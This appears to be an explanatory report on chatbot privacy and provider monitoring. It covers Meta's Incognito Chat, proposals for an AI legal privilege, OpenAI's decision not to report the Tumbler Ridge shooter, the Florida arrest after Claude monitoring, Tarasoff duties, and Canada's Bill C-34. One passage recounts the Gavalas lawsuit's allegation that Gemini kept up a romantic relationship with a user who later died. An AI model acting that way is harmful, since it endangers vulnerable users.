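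Two months before Meta's announcement, Christakis had proposed a similar feature called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects such as health. The provider could not use these chats for training or advertising, would keep them only briefly, and could let people read them only in narrow cases with the user's consent. Technical barriers would enforce these limits as far as possible. Incognito Chat forgets everything when the user leaves, whereas Sealed Mode would let the chatbot keep memories inside the mode. That might make it much more useful to someone managing a long illness.

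Incognito Chat still has safeguards. The model can refuse dangerous requests or direct a suicidal user to help, and classifiers run inside the sealed hardware. But nobody at Meta learns when a safeguard is triggered, and no reviewer will catch what the safeguards miss.

The mode also destroys evidence. Adam Raine's father found his son's ChatGPT conversations on a phone, but a parent whose child had used Incognito Chat would probably find nothing, and Meta would have no log. Adomonline's *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot* reports the concern that no one could find out whether such a chat had contributed to a death. If the baker had used this mode, she could repeat what she remembered about the accountant's supposed conviction, but neither she nor Meta could produce the text. Meta also couldn't find other people who had read the accusation, or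 count how many had received the wrong answer about ibuprofen.

Christakis and Swire sum up the legal consequence as "no knowledge, no liability". Many lawsuits against chatbot providers rely on what the company knew, and Meta would have no record of what an Incognito user discussed. Plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known enough to act, but they would have to focus on how it designed and tested the chatbot before release, including what it trained the model to refuse and where it set the classifiers' thresholds.

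Outside tests would also matter more, and in one way they would be easier. An Incognito chat has no stored memories, so a tester's new conversation is closer to a real user's than it is with an ordinary account.

Police have long complained that encrypted messaging hides evidence. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators have many other sources, such as location records and cloud backups. That reply is weaker for a family suing over a chatbot's advice, because location records don't show what the chatbot wrote. Christakis and Swire also point out an important difference from encrypted messaging services, which carry other people's words, whereas Meta can't inspect what its own chatbot writes.

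### Could the user's phone report the harm?

Under Meta's design, a person at the company can review part of a conversation only if the user reports it. Reporting works when users recognise the harm and are willing to reveal it, so it misses cases like the baker, who didn't know the answer was false, and a man planning an attack, who won't report himself. It also fails when the user has died.

A phone could restore much of the lost evidence by keeping an encrypted copy of the conversation signed by the sealed hardware, like the verifiable copy that an ordinary provider could give its users. The user would have to switch this on, and the copy would carry the same risks if somebody else got into the phone.

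Patterns are harder to restore, but phones could report statistics with deliberate errors. Suppose each phone records whether a safety classifier was triggered that week. With a 50% chance, it reports the truth. Otherwise, it reports yes or no at random, with equal probability. A yes from one phone reveals little about its owner. Across all phones, the share of yeses will be about 25% plus half the true share, so the provider can estimate the true share without knowing which users triggered the classifier.

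The method needs a very large number of phones to measure a rare problem. If 0.15% of users triggered the classifier, about 25.075% of phones would report a yes. With a million phones, the typical error in the estimate is nearly 0.09 percentage points, more than half the rate the provider is trying to measure. With 100 million phones, it falls to about 0.009 points.

Such statistics could show whether conversations about suicide were becoming more common. They wouldn't reveal the ibuprofen error unless the classifier already checked drug advice, and they could never identify the few people who had read about the accountant. Having phones automatically send suspicious conversations to Meta could do more, but it would break the promise that led people to choose the mode.

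### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

A legal privilege lets people keep certain communications, such as what they tell their lawyer, out of court. In June 2025 Sam Altman suggested an "AI privilege" because he thinks talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

Without a legal privilege, people who sue can find their chats used against them. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, claiming that their apps had caused addiction and mental health problems. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that defence lawyers' filings put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT in the public court record, including a question about something his father had said. Someone harmed by a chatbot might reasonably hesitate to sue if it could expose their chats in the same way.

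*United States v. Heppner* tested whether existing privileges cover conversations with AI. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude when they searched his home.

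In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
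- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer when he used Claude. Rakoff thought this point was closer, and suggested that the answer might differ if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it.

Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, a separate protection for material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

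The second reason connects privilege to monitoring, because the rights a provider reserves can weaken its users' position in court. A user of Incognito Chat could argue more strongly that the conversation was confidential, but would still lose under Rakoff's first reason.

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that Rakoff misread existing law. Courts already protect some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, such as interpreters, if the client needs them to get legal help, whether the lawyer or the client chose the interpreter. A client who uses a chatbot to organise facts for an overworked public defender might meet that test. Roth and Wexler add that the federal rules on work product protect material that parties prepare themselves, as well as their lawyers' work. Their reading seems stronger on work product, where the rules mention parties explicitly,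 than on privilege, where a client would have to show that the chatbot was necessary and not just convenient.

Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan let a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer keep her ChatGPT conversations about the case private, according to *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers*. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) makes a much narrower proposal than Altman's. It would extend work-product protection to the chats of people who represent themselves in court, including the chatbot's replies.

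Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, objects that privileges protect relationships with people who have professional duties and can lose their licences. A chatbot's provider has no comparable duty, and even an intimate diary isn't privileged. Robbins also fears that companies would use the privilege to keep regulators away from their systems. He prefers laws that limit what providers keep and use, and would have judges decide when anyone else may see it.

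The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* raises practical problems with a legal privilege for chatbot conversations. Legislators would have to decide which conversations to cover and what exceptions to make for fraud and threats to life. People might paste ordinary documents into a chatbot to hide them from a court. It would also be hard to justify keeping chats from a judge while the provider could still use them for advertising.

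The effect of a privilege on accountability depends on who holds it. If the user holds it, an injured user could waive it and sue, as could a dead user's estate in many cases. If the provider could invoke it for itself, the provider could hide evidence of its own mistakes. Even a privilege held only by users would hurt the accountant, since the baker could refuse to reveal what the chatbot had told her about a criminal conviction. Legislators could reduce that problem by making the privilege cover what users write about themselves but not what the chatbot says about other people.

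## When must a company act on what its monitoring finds?

No law in the United States or Canada clearly requires a chatbot's provider to call the police when its monitoring finds a user who may be planning to kill someone. American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they can mostly choose whether to report threats of violence. A provider that tells the authorities about a conversation on its own initiative makes a *proactive referral*. A federal court in California now has to consider whether OpenAI can be liable for not making one.

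### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the lawsuits filed later, the system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). Reviewers at OpenAI then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police.

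OpenAI banned the account. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the user's conversations did not show the signs of "credible and imminent planning" that its policy required.

She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not detect her. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

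O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, set out this history in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February. She added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account.

O'Leary did not say when the criteria changed, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for a similar review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

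In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman that month, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. According to Claims Journal (2026), their complaints allege that OpenAI did not want to have to contact the police each time its safety team spotted a dangerous user. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims. The province also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

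### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first answers that it followed its own rule on the evidence it had. This deserves some weight, because the June messages look different to someone who knows what happened in February. O'Leary wrote that the company also has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who have done nothing wrong. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but would judge the company on its process and whether it followed that process.

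The plaintiffs allege in their September complaints that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no role. Emails from June 2025 should settle much of this dispute if the case reaches discovery.

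OpenAI also wants the cases moved to Canada and filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). A Canadian judge would not have to follow the Californian precedent on therapists that the plaintiffs want to extend.

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims on their merits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI argues that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

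The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions, wrote that she would use another company's AI, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they help less against the claim that it should have warned somebody, since each refusal means the software had detected a request it should not fulfil. The first account was closed in June, so the exchanges after the autumn updates must have taken place on an account OpenAI says it didn't know about. ChatGPT may have answered her safely there, but nobody at the company connected the requests with the person it had banned.

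### The arrest in Florida

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, recount the case from news reports and could not confirm an indictment or a trial. She says she used Claude as a diary, according to one of those reports, by Cybernews.

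The charge raises the question of whether someone can threaten the sheriff in a message the sheriff was never meant to see. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person view them. The only other people who could view hers were Anthropic's staff, so the monitoring that exposed the threat may also satisfy an element of the crime. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat. A woman who thought she was writing in a diary has a good argument that she did not ignore that risk recklessly.

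Companies will tend to learn from the mistakes the public can see, which are mostly failures to report. After Tumbler Ridge, everyone could see what OpenAI had failed to stop, but nobody can say whether Anthropic prevented an attack or had a harmless person arrested.

### The duty of therapists

American law already imposes a duty to act on a private confession of violent intent. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians thought he should be confined and told the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

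People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

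California later narrowed the rule by statute to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that do neither.

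Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for a narrow duty of this kind for AI companies. It would start with conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous, and courts would develop the details case by case.

### Does the duty fit a chatbot's provider?

OpenAI's strongest argument is that no special relationship exists. A therapist accepts a patient and takes responsibility for the treatment, while ChatGPT serves anyone who signs up. Still, California's courts have recognised new special relationships. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the state's supreme court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. But that duty was to the university's own students, whereas the children in Tumbler Ridge had no connection with OpenAI.

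The argument is easier to make for a chatbot that offers therapy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* calls it legally plausible that courts could extend *Tarasoff* to such apps. The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* for part of their case. The rule that bystanders need not intervene doesn't protect a company whose product made an attack more likely, because that company isn't a bystander. If the logs show that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the shooter, ordinary negligence law might be enough.

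Knowledge of the danger is easier to establish. Lior considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because software had flagged the first account and people had read the conversations. The second account is much harder for the plaintiffs because they would have to show that OpenAI should have discovered a danger it says it did not see.

The duty in *Tarasoff* also depends on therapists being able to judge who is dangerous. Lior points out that even trained clinicians struggle to predict violence, and asks how a moderator could do better. A moderator has never met the user and usually can't ask a follow-up question. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts assess difficult cases, which makes the comparison with clinicians somewhat fairer. But a large provider has hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist sees a few dozen patients, so even an accurate system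 would flag many harmless people.

The case may depend on whether the court requires an identifiable victim. Poddar's therapist could work out who was in danger. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. California's supreme court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child. Other courts have asked only whether harm to someone like the victim was foreseeable. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat "against real people". If the user's messages pointed to a particular school or family, *Thompson* would help OpenAI much less.

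Breaking a confidence is a more serious step for a therapist than for a technology company, which has no professional duty of secrecy. Lior takes this as a reason to require companies to act, since weak privacy protection makes disclosure easier to justify. That argument is uncomfortable because it makes the law's failure to protect users a reason to expose them further. Cheon and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user unless it can justify doing more.

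Finally, a warning has to be capable of preventing harm. Poddar's clinicians did call the police, but that didn't save Tarasoff. OpenAI would have called the RCMP eight months before the shooting, about a user whose messages, in its view, did not show an imminent plan. The plaintiffs will have to show that the RCMP would probably have prevented the attack, for example by removing weapons from the home.

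The comparison fits suicide even less well, because there is no third party to protect. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father sued in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who had what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior suggests that adults might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. OpenAI introduced an optional version of this in May 2026. A small team reviews each case before notifying the contact and doesn't share the conversation.

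*Tarasoff* therefore fits best when somebody at the company has read a serious threat against a person they could identify. It offers little support for a duty to find threats in conversations nobody has read.

### What companies tell users about referrals

Users can't easily find out what would lead a company to report them. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and compared them with conditions drawn partly from the rules for therapists, health records and stored communications.

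One proposal sets eight criteria for when and how a company should refer a conversation to an outside body, such as a crisis service or the police. A referral should concern serious harm to life or safety, and normally the danger should be imminent and the target identifiable. A person should make the decision from facts in the conversation, and the company should publish in advance which facts count. The company should choose a suitable recipient, which for self-harm usually means a crisis service instead of the police, and send only the information needed. The state should separately control any use of the conversation to punish the user. Users should know the procedure beforehand and hear about a referral once the danger has passed.

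The table summarises what the companies' documents disclose about three of these conditions.

| | Grounds for telling others about a conversation | Only if the danger is imminent? | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credible risk of violence to others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, and crimes against the company, its staff or customers | No | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and protecting property | No | Not stated |
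| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | No | Not stated |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | No | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to safety, rights or property | No | Not stated |

OpenAI looks best here only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy. The privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments for reasons that include protecting its property, and OpenAI doesn't say which document prevails. None of the six companies says which facts trigger a referral, requires an identifiable target or promises to tell the user afterwards.

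The study covers what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. For example, Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents that a person will review messages before a referral, but staff did review them in the Florida case. The three evaluators also co-wrote the study. They agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently but not that the criteria are right.

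Cheon and colleagues would allow a narrow exception when a user describes concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, without giving a date or target. A reviewer would have to confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. This compromise is sensible because requiring a date would miss people who are getting ready, and dropping the requirement would encourage companies to report users for what they might do one day.

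Christakis found that companies also mostly don't disclose how many referrals they make. Their regular reports on government requests count how often the authorities ask for data, not how often the companies make referrals. OpenAI does publish the number of reports it makes of child sexual abuse material, about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, but the law requires those reports, so the figure doesn't show how OpenAI handles threats of violence.

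### Canada's bill

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would make some of this public. A new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies and other online services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk, although the commission could add stricter conditions.

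These would be guidelines, not a duty to report. A company wouldn't break the law just by ignoring them, though a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. The bill also states that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content.

It does require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human responds. Providers would need some automated monitoring to recognise that intention, but nobody at the company would have to read the conversation.

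Each company covered by the chatbot rules would have to publish its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, and the number of times it notified them. The company would leave out the circumstances of each case and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Geist had called for similar disclosure in March. He opposes lower thresholds for reporting, partly because companies that handle email and stored documents might then have to meet the same standard.

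British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Giansante argues for an enforceable reporting duty, noting that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals also have reporting duties. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy replies that requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations would raise serious privacy and constitutional concerns. It would prefer rules on how companies design chatbots.

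The government's own legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. The justice minister presented the review to Parliament on 19 October.

### The incentive not to look

The plaintiffs' best evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases is that OpenAI noticed the shooter. If the company had never scanned her conversations, there would have been no flag, internal debate or decision to criticise. A rule that makes companies liable only for threats they know about therefore favours companies that monitor less.

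Moderating content has exposed online services to liability before. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court held that an online service could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A few years earlier, a court had found a rival service not liable because it didn't review what people posted. Congress passed section 230 in part so that companies wouldn't be penalized for moderating.

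Lior sees the same danger in an overbroad duty to warn, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse when a company has clear evidence that its users are being seriously harmed. That reasoning may count against a provider that switches off its detectors after a lawsuit, but it would be harder to apply to a service such as Meta's Incognito Chat, whose design prevents the company from reading any conversation. Meta can say that it chose this design to protect privacy, and its users may well agree.

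Providers have other reasons to monitor conversations, including keeping fraudsters off their services and avoiding bad publicity. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection of banned users who return. But the company decides how sensitive its detectors are and how many people it hires to read the results. A provider worried about liability could keep its monitoring but make it less thorough, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

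### Rules that could change the incentive

The table compares six possible rules.

| | What it does for a provider that would rather not look | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for known threats only | Rewards it | Leaves victims of unmonitored users without a claim |
| Liability for threats it should have found | Exposes it to lawsuits after an attack | No clear limit on how much to monitor |
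| Duty to monitor | Forbids its approach | Software examines everyone's conversations |
| Protection for good-faith reports | Little | Encourages reports about harmless people |
| Protection for careful decisions, whether or not it reports | Gives it a reason to look | Somebody has to check the procedure |
| Published detection and referral figures | Makes its approach easier to see | Numbers don't show whether decisions were right |

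Requiring companies to monitor conversations is the most direct answer, but in the United States it could make what they find unusable in criminal trials. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not those a company chooses to make. If a statute forced companies to search conversations, a court might treat them as agents of the state and exclude what they found. The American law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report material they know about while stating that they need not search for it.

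American law requires banks to monitor for suspicious transactions and report them, penalizes banks that miss them, and protects banks from customers who sue over a report. A bank therefore risks little by reporting too much, and in 2023 the authorities received about 4.6 million reports. Police could not usefully follow up nearly that many reports about people's conversations with chatbots. Cheon and colleagues cite research that found poor-quality reports and overloaded investigators even in the system for reporting child abuse material, where the content itself is often illegal.

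Legal protection for good-faith reports would do little by itself to encourage monitoring. Most American states already give people who report a suspected crime in good faith some protection against defamation claims. Providers have more to fear from lawsuits by the victims of someone they failed to report, so removing the remaining risk of reporting would push them towards reporting users even in doubtful cases. The protection also wouldn't help a company that reviewed a conversation carefully and reasonably decided not to report the user.

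A better rule would protect careful decisions, whether or not the provider chose to act. A provider would qualify for protection if a trained person reviewed the flagged conversation promptly, applied published criteria and recorded the reasons. If the user later attacked somebody, a court would judge the decision by what was known at the time. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the court would ask whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable and whether, as the plaintiffs allege, executives overruled the people trained to apply it.

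The protection should also depend on a minimum standard of detection, or a company could qualify by flagging almost nothing. A regulator could test detection with invented users and compare the results with the company's published figures. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. That problem would remain if each company wrote and graded its own procedure.

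Sealed services such as Incognito Chat could not meet a requirement for human review. A legislature could exempt them, but that would give other providers a legal reason to copy the design. It could instead require them to pass outside tests of how the chatbot responds to a user who announces an attack, while accepting that nobody would call the police if a real user announced one.
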